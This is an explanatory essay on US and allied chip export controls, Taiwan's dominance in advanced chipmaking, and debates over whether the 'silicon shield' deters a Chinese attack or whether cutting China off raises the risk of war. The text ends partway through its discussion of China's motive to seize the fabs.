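# Chip export controls and the risk of war over Taiwan

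## What do the chip controls deny China, and what does Taiwan make?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of the machines that make those chips. Japan and the Netherlands, home to some of the most important companies that make these machines, also restrict sales. This policy of chip denial is meant to limit how much computing power, or compute, Chinese companies and the Chinese military can use for AI. Most of these advanced chips are made in Taiwan, an island of 23 million people roughly 160 km off the Chinese coast. Taiwan governs itself, but the People's Republic of China claims it as its territory.

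Analysts disagree about how this arrangement affects the risk of war. Some argue that China has less to lose by attacking Taiwan if it cannot buy the island's best chips, and that it might gain by seizing or disabling the factories. Critics reply that Taiwan's role in the chip trade deters an attack, or that captured factories would not run, and some think chips hardly affect Beijing's decision. Much of the disagreement is about which chips China can still buy, where each step of production happens, and what a blockade would stop that a coast-guard inspection would not.

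### From design to finished accelerator

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI processors, and its smaller rival AMD design chips but own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

Work in the foundry's factory, or fab, begins with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon about as wide as a dinner plate. Machines lay down a thin film, project the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating (lithography), etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat the process for the next layer. An advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of steps over several months before it is cut into chips. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. A power failure or a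 bad batch of chemicals can ruin wafers weeks into the process, so fabs run day and night and their operators fear interruptions.

The key product for AI is the accelerator, a processor for training and running AI models. It needs one more manufacturing stage, called advanced packaging, which joins the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory into one unit. The memory has to sit right beside the processor because the processor calculates far faster than ordinary memory can feed it data. This delicate work still happens largely in Taiwan.

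"Leading edge" refers to the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume production at a given time. A process that was leading edge five years ago no longer is, even if the fab still runs it at full capacity. Companies label their processes in nanometres (7, 5, 3 and so on), and a smaller number means a newer process, though the numbers stopped matching the size of any part of the chip long ago.

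Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying enormous tables of numbers, and engineers split this work across thousands of accelerators. A newer manufacturing process fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation, so the same building and power supply yield more compute. A developer with older chips can make up part of the difference by buying more of them or writing more efficient software. Chinese firms have done some of this. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, gives two examples: the AI company DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly needed far less computing than American firms typically use, and the telecommunications group Huawei, which has sold phones with 7-nanometre processors from a domestic fab. The controls make compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers but have not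 shut them out of AI.

### How much of the world's supply is Taiwanese?

A commonly cited figure is that Taiwan controls more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips. *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times in the spring of 2026, gives this figure but does not specify which processes count as leading edge, or whether the share refers to wafers, revenue or factory capacity.

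Taiwan's share depends on each of those choices. If the term covers only the newest one or two processes, Taiwan's share is very high, and the only other notable producers are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. If it extends back to 7 nanometres, China's own foundries count too. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which count towards Taiwan's share when production is sorted by company but not when it is sorted by location. Location is the better basis for the questions that follow, because a war would hit places rather than companies. The 90% is best read as a rough figure for the newest processes, and Taiwan's share of all chips is far lower.

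A percentage for AI accelerators would run into the same problems of definition, and packaging would complicate it further. The main designers' dependence on Taiwan is clearer. According to the column in The Straits Times, Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom have no viable alternative manufacturer at the scale they need, and even chips from American fabs must be sent to Taiwan for packaging. A count of wafers would therefore understate the dependence, because a processor made in Arizona adds to America's share of fabrication even though nobody can turn it into a working accelerator at scale without Taiwan.

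Washington has been trying to change this. The Chips Act of 2022 authorised $52 billion in subsidies for American chipmaking, and President Trump has since used tariffs to push foreign chipmakers to build in the United States. According to the same column, there are more than 100 projects in 28 states, worth over $500 billion, and a 2024 industry forecast had American capacity tripling by 2032. That forecast covers chipmaking in general, so it gives little indication of when the United States could make and package accelerators in quantity without Taiwan.

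Taiwan also makes many older-generation chips. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that these go into cars, consumer electronics, industrial equipment and weapons, and that losing them would disrupt supply chains in almost every sector of the American economy. The export controls mostly don't restrict these chips. Chinese carmakers, for example, can still buy Taiwanese chips that are of no use to AI laboratories, so it is an overstatement to say that China is cut off from Taiwan's chips.

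### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

Before the general controls, the US government barred foundries from using American tools or software to make chips for Huawei without a licence. TSMC, which cannot run its fabs without American tools, stopped supplying Huawei. The restriction relied on the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington claim authority over chips made abroad, including in Taiwan, if American technology went into making them.

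In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export-control system, extended the approach from one company to all of China. Its new rules restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and advanced graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI accelerators descend from. They also barred American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese fabs. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that fell just below the performance limits. A year later BIS changed the limits to cover those versions and extended the controls to the foreign offices and subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. It expanded the rules again in 2024.

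American equipment makers have competitors abroad, so controls on tools depend on allies. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, and both the Netherlands and Japan require licences for some less advanced equipment. The cost to both countries is considerable. China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2023, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, and those sales were of older machines that the rules still allowed.

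American policy then wavered. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. In May, days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful accelerator from Hopper, the generation before its best chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports.

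BIS put the change into a rule on 15 January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions. Sales could not reduce supply for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US buyers. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, which meant importing them first and paying a 25% tariff. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.

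Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for export between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee licensing data reported in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. But Beijing held back most of the imports. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland, and several large Chinese internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

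Taiwan has promised to bring its law closer to the American one. Exporting AI chips to China without authorisation is not currently a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors have to charge smugglers with some other offence. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said in an interview on 12 October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its list of controlled goods, which would make it a criminal offence to ship restricted AI hardware to China. He gave no starting date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Kung tied the plan to commitments in this year's trade agreement with the United States, so Taiwan is moving towards enforcing chip controls itself in addition to being subject to American rules.

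### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The largest tightening of the chip controls in the Trump years took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly targets rented computing. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best accelerators, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in other countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this made Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand some of the top importers of AI chips.

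The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS sets the limit at a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's peak number of operations per second (in trillions) by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Developers train leading models on clusters many times that size, so the limit allows little more than small projects. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

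BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats that reading as contestable. BIS's reading would mean that years of ordinary business in South-East Asia were unlawful, so a good deal of money is at stake.

Licences were already required for shipments to about 40 countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. The November rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and it tightens the duties of foundries and packaging firms. A foundry cannot always know what a customer will do with a chip, so American rules make it presume that certain chips from advanced processes are restricted data-centre chips unless there is good evidence to the contrary. The National Law Review's *BIS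 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule removes two ways of rebutting this presumption when the designer is in China or another listed country, or has a parent company there. In most such cases the designer itself now needs approved or authorised status. Taiwanese design firms can qualify as authorised but Israeli ones cannot, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In practice, this makes it harder for a Chinese AI-chip designer to place an order with TSMC by describing the product as something else.

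The rule came during a crisis at Nvidia. Chief executive Jensen Huang, the most prominent advocate of selling to China, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.) KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after the White House intervened. While he was out, his stand-in, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), which surveyed the dispute in early December, did not report that shipments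 had resumed.

So the H200 remains legal to sell under licence, but hardly any are being sold. Some chips reach China anyway. American officials allege that smugglers have brought in Nvidia hardware worth billions of dollars over the past few years, and Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Nobody outside the trade has a reliable count, so it is very uncertain how much the controls actually deny China.

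For now, further tightening looks more likely than relaxation. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett has said the administration will restrict high-end chips further if it confirms that some of the most advanced ones reached China, and Representative Michael McCaul expects bipartisan support for legislation in the next Congress. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports both remarks. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised unspecified countermeasures to the November rule.

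### The status quo across the strait

The "status quo" in the Taiwan dispute is an arrangement that no party regards as a settlement. Taiwan has its own elected government, armed forces and currency, but it has not declared formal independence from China. The People's Republic, founded in 1949, has never governed the island. It claims Taiwan, says it prefers peaceful unification, and reserves the right to use force. The United States recognises the government in Beijing, maintains unofficial relations with Taipei, sells it weapons, and leaves open whether American forces would defend it. Washington opposes unilateral changes by either side. Taipei accuses Beijing of gradually eroding the arrangement with military patrols near the island, while Beijing accuses Taipei of eroding it with steps towards independence.

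Outsiders can't easily judge how close this is to breaking down. The spring 2026 column in The Straits Times quoted the American intelligence agencies' unclassified assessment that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and had no fixed timetable for unification. At that time, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 20%. Such markets often overprice unlikely, distant events, so the assessment probably deserves more weight. But it addresses only a planned invasion, and Beijing has other ways to use force.

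### What an attack would do to chipmaking

The mildest of these is a quarantine, in which China's coast guard or customs service takes control of shipping to and from Taiwan and presents this as law enforcement. Officers might order ships to declare their cargo at a mainland port first, or board a few of them. Chips are light and valuable and mostly leave by air, so exports could continue for some time if the quarantine touched only ships. The greater threat would be to imports, because Taiwan buys nearly all its fuel abroad and the fabs depend on a steady supply of foreign materials and parts. Much of the island's electricity comes from natural gas, which is hard to store in bulk. Insurers and shipping lines could severely reduce these imports by staying away, even if Chinese officers let every cargo through. Beijing could also relax the quarantine at any point, with the fabs intact.

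A blockade is a military operation and is usually considered an act of war in law. China's navy and air force would threaten to attack ships and aircraft that tried to pass, closing the sea route for fuel and the air route for finished chips. Taiwan's government would have to ration electricity between homes, hospitals, the armed forces and the fabs. Chip production would fall and then probably stop. Most of the machines would survive, but restarting them would be slow and expensive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was referring to both a blockade and the destruction of the factories when he warned of "an economic apocalypse" in January 2026.

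Missile strikes could halt the fabs sooner. Chipmaking tools work to tolerances of a few billionths of a metre and need clean air, stable power and a floor that does not shake. Strikes on power stations or ports would be enough to stop production. Direct hits on the fabs would destroy equipment that only a handful of foreign companies make and could replace only slowly, so the loss would last well beyond any ceasefire.

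An invasion would probably combine all of this with a landing. TSMC's main fabs are in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, on the western plain that faces China and contains most of the plausible landing areas, so fighting could easily reach them. An invasion is also the only form of attack that could put Chinese soldiers inside the fabs. A blockade might also give China the fabs if Taiwan gave in, but missile strikes on them could only cut off their output for everyone, including the many Chinese firms that still buy from Taiwan. Military planners also discuss China seizing one of the small islands that Taiwan holds close to the mainland coast. That would leave the fabs undamaged, and its effect on the chip trade would depend on how frightened customers, insurers and foreign engineers became.

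## How is Taiwan's chip industry supposed to prevent a war?

Since 2000, some people have argued that Taiwan's chip industry is a "silicon shield" that helps keep China from attacking, because a war would damage chipmaking. The phrase covers two claims. The first is that China would hold back because it would lose chips its own economy needs. The second is that the United States and its allies would defend Taiwan to protect their own supply, and that Beijing knows this. Writers often treat these as one claim, but different policies weaken them. Export controls weaken the first by reducing what China would lose in a war, and subsidies for American fabs weaken the second by making the United States less dependent on Taiwan's chips.

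### From Craig Addison to Tsai Ing-wen

The phrase "silicon shield" comes from Craig Addison, a Hong Kong-based journalist who had edited an electronics trade magazine. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), he pointed out that the island had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. He wrote that an attack on TSMC or the laptop maker Quanta would indirectly hit IBM, Dell and Cisco and wipe trillions of dollars off technology shares. He compared Taiwan with Kuwait, where he thought the American-led coalition of 1991 had fought mostly to protect the supply of oil. The United States government had never promised to fight for Taiwan, but Addison thought it "highly probable" that it would. In May 2001, after President George W. Bush said American forces would protect the island, Addison wrote in the Taipei Times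 that intervention was "certain".

Both articles rest on American, Japanese and European dependence on Taiwan's chips. Addison does not argue in either that China needed the chips for itself. He mentions that the son of Jiang Zemin, then China's president, was a partner in a Shanghai chip venture with a Taiwanese businessman, but only as a reason to think Jiang would understand what a destroyed fab meant for the world's computer makers. In 2000 Addison wrote that the shield would give Taiwan "some protection". By 2009 he had gone further and argued in a documentary that the chip had guaranteed the island's survival, according to the Taipei Times (2009).

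Tsai Ing-wen, Taiwan's president from 2016 to 2024, brought the phrase to a much larger audience. In *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy*, an essay for the American journal Foreign Affairs, Tsai (2021) called the industry a silicon shield that lets Taiwan "protect itself and others" when authoritarian regimes try to disrupt supply chains. She did not explain whom the shield deters, or how. Most of her essay is about democracy, Taiwan's position in the western Pacific, and its purchases of weapons such as mobile anti-ship missiles, so she was not proposing to rely on chips alone.

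The two-part version was standard by 2023, when an analyst from the Center for Strategic and International Studies set it out in Foreign Policy's *Taipei Fears Washington Is Weakening Its Silicon Shield*. Writers in 2026 mostly use the phrase "silicon shield" to ask how much protection the chip industry still provides. Political scientist Roger Chifeng Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) is typical in treating the shield as leverage that depends on circumstances and can become a liability, because the same concentration of fabs also gives other countries a reason to coerce Taiwan or build supply chains that bypass it.

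### Would the loss of chips stop Beijing?

For Taiwan's chip industry to prevent a war, China's leaders have to know that they would lose access to chips if they attacked, see that loss as a reason not to attack, and give it more weight than their political goals.

Addison worried that Chinese officers did not realise what the loss of a fab would do, but was reassured that Jiang had trained as an engineer and served as electronics minister. Ignorance is less of a problem now, because Beijing has had public targets for chip self-sufficiency for a decade and the American controls have kept the subject in front of its leaders since 2022. They could still misjudge how long the loss would last, since a leader who expects Taiwan to surrender within a week may also expect the fabs to be running again by the end of the year.

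Addison thought the shield protected Taiwan against everything from a blockade to a missile barrage, but China could quarantine shipping without interrupting chip exports, at least at first. The fear of losing chips therefore gives Beijing a reason to choose milder forms of pressure, but little reason to refrain from pressure altogether.

How much China would lose in a full-scale attack depends on the type of chip. Taiwan supplied about 36% of China's imported chips in 2024, according to the news site Domino Theory. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, a paper from the Stockholm think tank ISDP, puts China's share of Taiwan's chip exports at 53.8% in 2023, down from 61.2% in 2020. Many of these chips go into phones and computers that Chinese factories assemble for export. But export controls have already removed most of the advanced AI chips from this trade.

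Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator now at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Domino Theory that the claim about China applied better in 2000 than it does today. China was then trying to build a technology sector and needed Taiwanese help, while TSMC wanted China's cheap labour, growing market and tax breaks. Hsu thinks this mutual need would have kept China from destroying TSMC or seizing the island. Since then, the United States has restricted what TSMC can sell to China, and China has spent heavily on trying to do without TSMC.

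Hsu is probably right about the direction of change. China buys far more chips from Taiwan now than it did in 2000, so it has more to lose by volume, but Beijing now wants to end this dependence, and American policy pushes it the same way. Kuanchu Chou, a researcher at National Chengchi University in Taipei, told the same site that China wants self-sufficiency more than it wants the most advanced technology.

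Christopher McCallion, a fellow at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, made another argument against the claim that chips deter Beijing two days before the controls of October 2022 came out. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) argues that if the loss of chips is enough to deter Beijing, it will probably wait until it can make its own and then think seriously about attacking. If Beijing is instead willing to accept sanctions or a war with the United States, a chip shortage would add little to the harm it has already accepted.

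The dilemma is a weaker objection than it first appears. If China waits until it is self-sufficient in chips, it might wait ten or fifteen years, and that delay would be very valuable to Taiwan. McCallion also assumes that Beijing expects to suffer the other losses a war could bring. Beijing might instead hope that Washington would stay out and that sanctions would be weak. Losing Taiwan's chips would then be one of the few large losses it could not hope to avoid, because the fabs would stop production whatever Washington decided.

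David Sacks, a foreign-policy scholar (not the investor of the same name who has advised President Trump on AI), argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* that China cares more about keeping unification possible than about the economic damage from a war. China wanted unification long before there was a chip industry, he writes, and if Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack and accept the consequences. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the New York Times in 2023 that chips would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one.

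Sacks concedes, however, that Taiwan's chips act as a "brake" because Beijing would lose more by using force. This is hard to reconcile with his view that they do not make war less likely. Larger losses should make an attack somewhat less likely, unless Beijing is so far from attacking, or so set on it, that they would not affect its decision. His example, a declaration of independence, is also the case in which any economic deterrent is weakest, because Beijing would have to choose at once, with its central political claim at stake. In an ordinary year Beijing can wait, and losses that would not deter it after a declaration might well lead it to postpone an attack.

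Those who still defend the shield make roughly this modest claim. The Foreign Policy analyst wrote only that China's dependence "may tip" the calculation towards restraint. Meng Kit Tang, an aerospace engineer who writes on Taiwanese politics, argues in Ketagalan Media (2026) that the shield does not prevent conflict outright but would add enough to China's losses to shape Beijing's planning. How often Beijing comes close enough to a decision for that to matter depends on what it wants from Taiwan.

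### Would the United States fight for its supply?

The claim about the United States depends on similar assumptions. American leaders have to know what they would lose, see protecting it as a national interest, and care more about that than about avoiding a war with a nuclear power. Beijing also has to expect the United States to fight, because American willingness to do so won't deter it otherwise.

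Addison's own comparison with Kuwait shows how that last step can fail. He began his 2001 article by noting that Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait because he had concluded that Western countries would not interfere. Kuwait's oil may have brought a coalition to its rescue, but it did not prevent the invasion. Taiwan could likewise be valuable enough for the United States to defend and still be attacked.

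American leaders know that their country depends on Taiwan's chips. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, describes closed-door briefings at which national security officials told executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that even a blockade could cripple their industry. The doubts are about how Washington will respond. So far it has concluded that it should buy its chips elsewhere.

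McCallion thinks it would be irrational for the United States to fight for Taiwan's chips, because a war with China would harm it far more than losing them would. Defenders of the silicon shield can reply that the point of a threat is to avoid having to carry it out. That is true, but Beijing can make the same comparison and may decide that Washington is bluffing.

Fighting might not preserve the chip supply either. When Iraqi troops retreated from Kuwait in 1991, they set hundreds of oil wells on fire, but the oil was still in the ground and crews had put the fires out by the end of the year. If American forces drove off an invasion of Taiwan after weeks of missile strikes, however, there might be no working fabs left to protect. So chips give Washington a strong reason to threaten war in advance but a weaker one to fight once the fabs have stopped. A blockade is the main exception, because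 reopening the sea and air routes would eventually restore supply.

Many people in Taiwan think the United States would have reasons besides chips to defend the island. Chien-Huei Wu, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, told Domino Theory that the United States' interest lies in keeping its global leadership. Losing Taiwan would put China in direct confrontation with Japan, an American treaty ally, and would damage Washington's credibility. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) goes further and denies that a silicon shield exists. It says that the United States supported Taiwan when it was a dictatorship, and would value Taiwan's position even if its economy were the size of Guam's.

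If the United States has strong reasons besides chips to defend Taiwan, chips add little to the island's protection, and Taiwan has little to fear from building fabs abroad. If those other reasons are weak, chips look like a poor reason to risk a nuclear war. Chips would matter most if Washington were close to undecided. A president who already had strategic reasons to help might then find it easier to persuade Congress and the public if losing Taiwan's chips threatened to cause a depression.

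Belief in the shield may also do harm. McCallion suspects that it has contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending. The Taipei Times author worries that it makes Taiwan's friends look cynical and the Taiwanese look as if they are holding the world hostage.

### What can decades of peace prove?

China has not attacked the main island of Taiwan since the island began making the world's chips, but this is weaker evidence for the shield than it sounds, because China did not invade between 1949 and 1987 either, and TSMC was founded only in 1987. Addison saw the two aircraft carrier groups that President Clinton sent in 1996, after Chinese missile tests, partly as a message about Taiwan's exports. But the United States had also sent warships to the area in the 1950s, when China shelled islands that Taiwan held near the mainland coast and Taiwan had no chip exports to defend.

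In 2000, China may not have needed deterring, because it may not have been able to invade. Top American intelligence and military officials were saying it lacked the means, according to *How China Will Take Taiwan* (2000), a Washington Post opinion article whose author disagreed and expected an attack soon. China's forces have improved enormously since then, but in the same years Taiwan's chips became more important, China's economy came to depend more on foreign trade, and China's leaders continued to say they hoped for peaceful unification. American forces and nuclear weapons were there throughout. Because these factors all favoured peace at the same time, we can't tell from the absence of war how much each one contributed.

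The record is also too short to show whether the chip industry has prevented a war. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry halves the risk of war from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of 25 years without a war would then be about 78% with the industry and 60% without it, so peace over that period would be more likely than not in either case.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the Chinese leadership, such as records of a meeting where someone cited the loss of Taiwan's chips as a reason to wait. No such records are public. The Foreign Policy analyst accepted that nobody can measure how much the shield influences Xi Jinping, if at all. This uncertainty also weakens the sceptics' case. Chinese military flights near Taiwan have increased greatly since 2020, but that does not show that the shield has failed, since flights do not interrupt chip production.

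### Should Taiwan let its fabs go abroad?

If American dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island, every fab that TSMC builds in the United States seems to weaken that protection slightly. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2021) described a worldwide effort to move chip production out of Taiwan as an assault on its "industrial crown jewels". Chang, by then retired from TSMC, warned that American policy was hollowing out the industry and making the island less secure.

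Washington has since added tariffs to its subsidies. In a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwan promised $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its technology companies expand in the United States. In return, the United States cut its tariff on most Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. These terms come from a CNBC report that MEXC republished in Indonesian as *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026) reports that Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun responded that moving 40% of capacity was "impossible". In July TSMC nevertheless raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration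 Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

Taiwan's main safeguard is a rule that limits which chipmaking processes companies can use abroad. Under the version called N-2, a chipmaker can use a process abroad only if it is two generations behind the best one at home (N stands for the newest generation). Taiwan's deputy science minister, Lin Faa-jeng, told legislators in December 2025 that under this rule TSMC could take its 1.6-nanometre process abroad only once it had developed a 1.4- or 1.2-nanometre process in Taiwan, according to TVBS News' *Legislator questions Taiwan's technology export safeguards* (2025).

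The rule has changed often. In November 2024 Taiwan still required a gap of one generation, or N-1 (Taipei Times, 2024). By January 2025 the government had dropped that limit, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions*. By March a minister had told legislators that N-1 would apply to TSMC's new American investment, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC’s U.S. investment* (2025), and by December officials were discussing N-2.

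It is also unclear what counts as a generation. Lin's example is ambiguous, since 1.4 nanometres looks like one step beyond 1.6, not two. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* examines the effect on TSMC's fabs in Arizona. The first fab makes chips of the 4- and 5-nanometre generation and complies easily. The second is due to start making 3-nanometre chips in 2027. TSMC's best process in Taiwan will then be two generations ahead if the 1.6-nanometre process counts as a new generation, but only one if it counts as an improved version of the 2-nanometre process.

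The legal basis for the generation rule is no firmer. In April 2025 the legislature amended Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, and the government can now require companies to get approval before making investments abroad that involve particular countries or technologies, according to the law firm Lee and Li. Officials could use this power to enforce a generation rule. But in November 2025 the lawyer Chen Yen-po told Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's national news agency, that the economy ministry had not yet updated its regulations to match. He said that only one of TSMC's foreign fabs, in Nanjing, China, came under specific restrictions.

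For now TSMC has its own reasons to keep its newest work in Taiwan. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC that launching a new process means sending hundreds of engineers back and forth between research and production sites there. Sravan Kundojjala of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that this leaves Arizona four to five years behind, and he expects the silicon shield to stay strong until the end of the decade. The American fabs will also be small compared with those in Taiwan for years, and they still rely on Taiwan for packaging, so they leave much of the dependence on Taiwan in place.

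Some Taiwanese think that building fabs abroad makes the island safer. Kristy Hsu, an economist at the Chung-hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, told the website Domino Theory that most people in Taiwan credit "chip diplomacy" for increased support from America, Japan and Europe. Congress received at least 41 notices of new arms sales to Taiwan between 2017, when talks about an Arizona fab began, and 2024, compared with 27 in the previous decade, according to the site. Chinese military pressure also rose in those years, which could by itself explain the increase.

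Tang compares Taiwan's chips to the Confederacy's cotton. In 1861 the Confederacy grew about three-quarters of the world's cotton and expected Britain and France to intervene in the American Civil War to keep their mills supplied. Both countries stayed out and instead used stockpiles, bought cotton from Egypt and India, and put up with mass unemployment in their mill towns. Chips are much harder to replace than cotton, as Tang acknowledges, so Taiwan has more time. But his example suggests that countries may respond to dependence by ending it rather than fighting for their supplier.

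The N-2 rule can only partly slow this, because it limits how new a foreign fab's process may be but not how many chips the fab makes. AI accelerators also do not always use the newest process. Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses a 4-nanometre-class process, a type TSMC already runs in Arizona. In October 2026 TSMC confirmed that it was considering fabs in Texas and discussing a role in Terafab, a huge chip plant planned by Elon Musk, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. The two sides had not yet agreed on anything, including who would run the plant. Morningstar analysts estimated that matching the project's full scale would triple TSMC's effective capacity. Even with processes two generations old, a plant of that size would reduce American dependence on Taiwan far more than TSMC's Arizona fabs would.

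## Why might cutting China off make an attack more likely?

Export controls change what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, and perhaps what it would gain. Writers who think the controls make war more likely have three mechanisms in mind, and often switch between them within a single article.

If China no longer gets Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose if the fabs stop (the lost stake). It might also attack to get the fabs or their output for itself (the acquisition motive), or to cut the United States off from the chips, even if China ends up with none (the denial motive).

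Losing its stake in Taiwan's chips would only remove a reason for China to hold back, so it matters only if Beijing already has some other reason to attack. Wanting to capture the fabs, or to deny them to America, would itself be a reason. Capturing them would require leaving them intact, whereas denying them to America could be done with missiles. Burdette and Demelash make a similar distinction in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. They ask whether states might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals.

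### Less to lose

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and has lived in Taipei on and off for over 20 years, has warned since 2020, when Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, that cutting China off risked weakening a deterrent to war. He wrote that China and the United States both needed TSMC, so a war that damaged its fabs would be devastating. He repeated the warning more strongly in *Chips and China*, three weeks after the October 2022 controls came out, asking "what use is TSMC to China?" if China could no longer buy cutting-edge chips. He was much more worried than before, but still doubted that there would be a war, because the American and Chinese economies depended so heavily on each other.

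By February 2025, Thompson had also compared the two countries' reliance on TSMC. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* described Chinese companies learning to manage without TSMC, while American AI companies relied on it completely. Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes on a 7-nanometre process, are less efficient than Nvidia's, but China can partly make up for that by building more data centres and power stations. In Thompson's view, American policy had made China less dependent on Taiwan just as the United States was becoming more dependent on it. The International Center for Law & Economics draws a similar inference. Chinese leaders might calculate that a war would hurt America more than China, which could make them more willing to start one.

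Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, went further in a December 2022 commentary in the Taipei Times, warning that cutting China off entirely from advanced chips could leave it with "nothing to lose by invading". That can't be literally true, because China would still lose soldiers, foreign trade and the ordinary chips it buys from Taiwan in bulk. But the argument depends only on China having less to lose than before.

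Even the weaker claim matters only if chips were among Beijing's reasons for restraint. It also depends on what Beijing expects, because China's stake includes the chips it hopes to buy later. If Chinese leaders think a future American president will relax the controls, as Trump did for the H200, they still have a reason to want TSMC undamaged.

The controls are also not the only reason China's stake in Taiwan's fabs is shrinking. They probably sped up a separation that China already wanted. The restrictions on chipmaking machines even help preserve that stake, because they slow China's own fabs and so prolong its need for Taiwan's. This is why Thompson would sell China the chips but withhold the machines.

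### A prize worth capturing

Seizing TSMC's fabs would add little to China's chip supply while Chinese companies can buy any chip TSMC makes, but if they are cut off, it becomes one of the few ways to get the best chips in quantity. Similarly, Japan went to war in 1941 partly to seize oil after America stopped selling it any.

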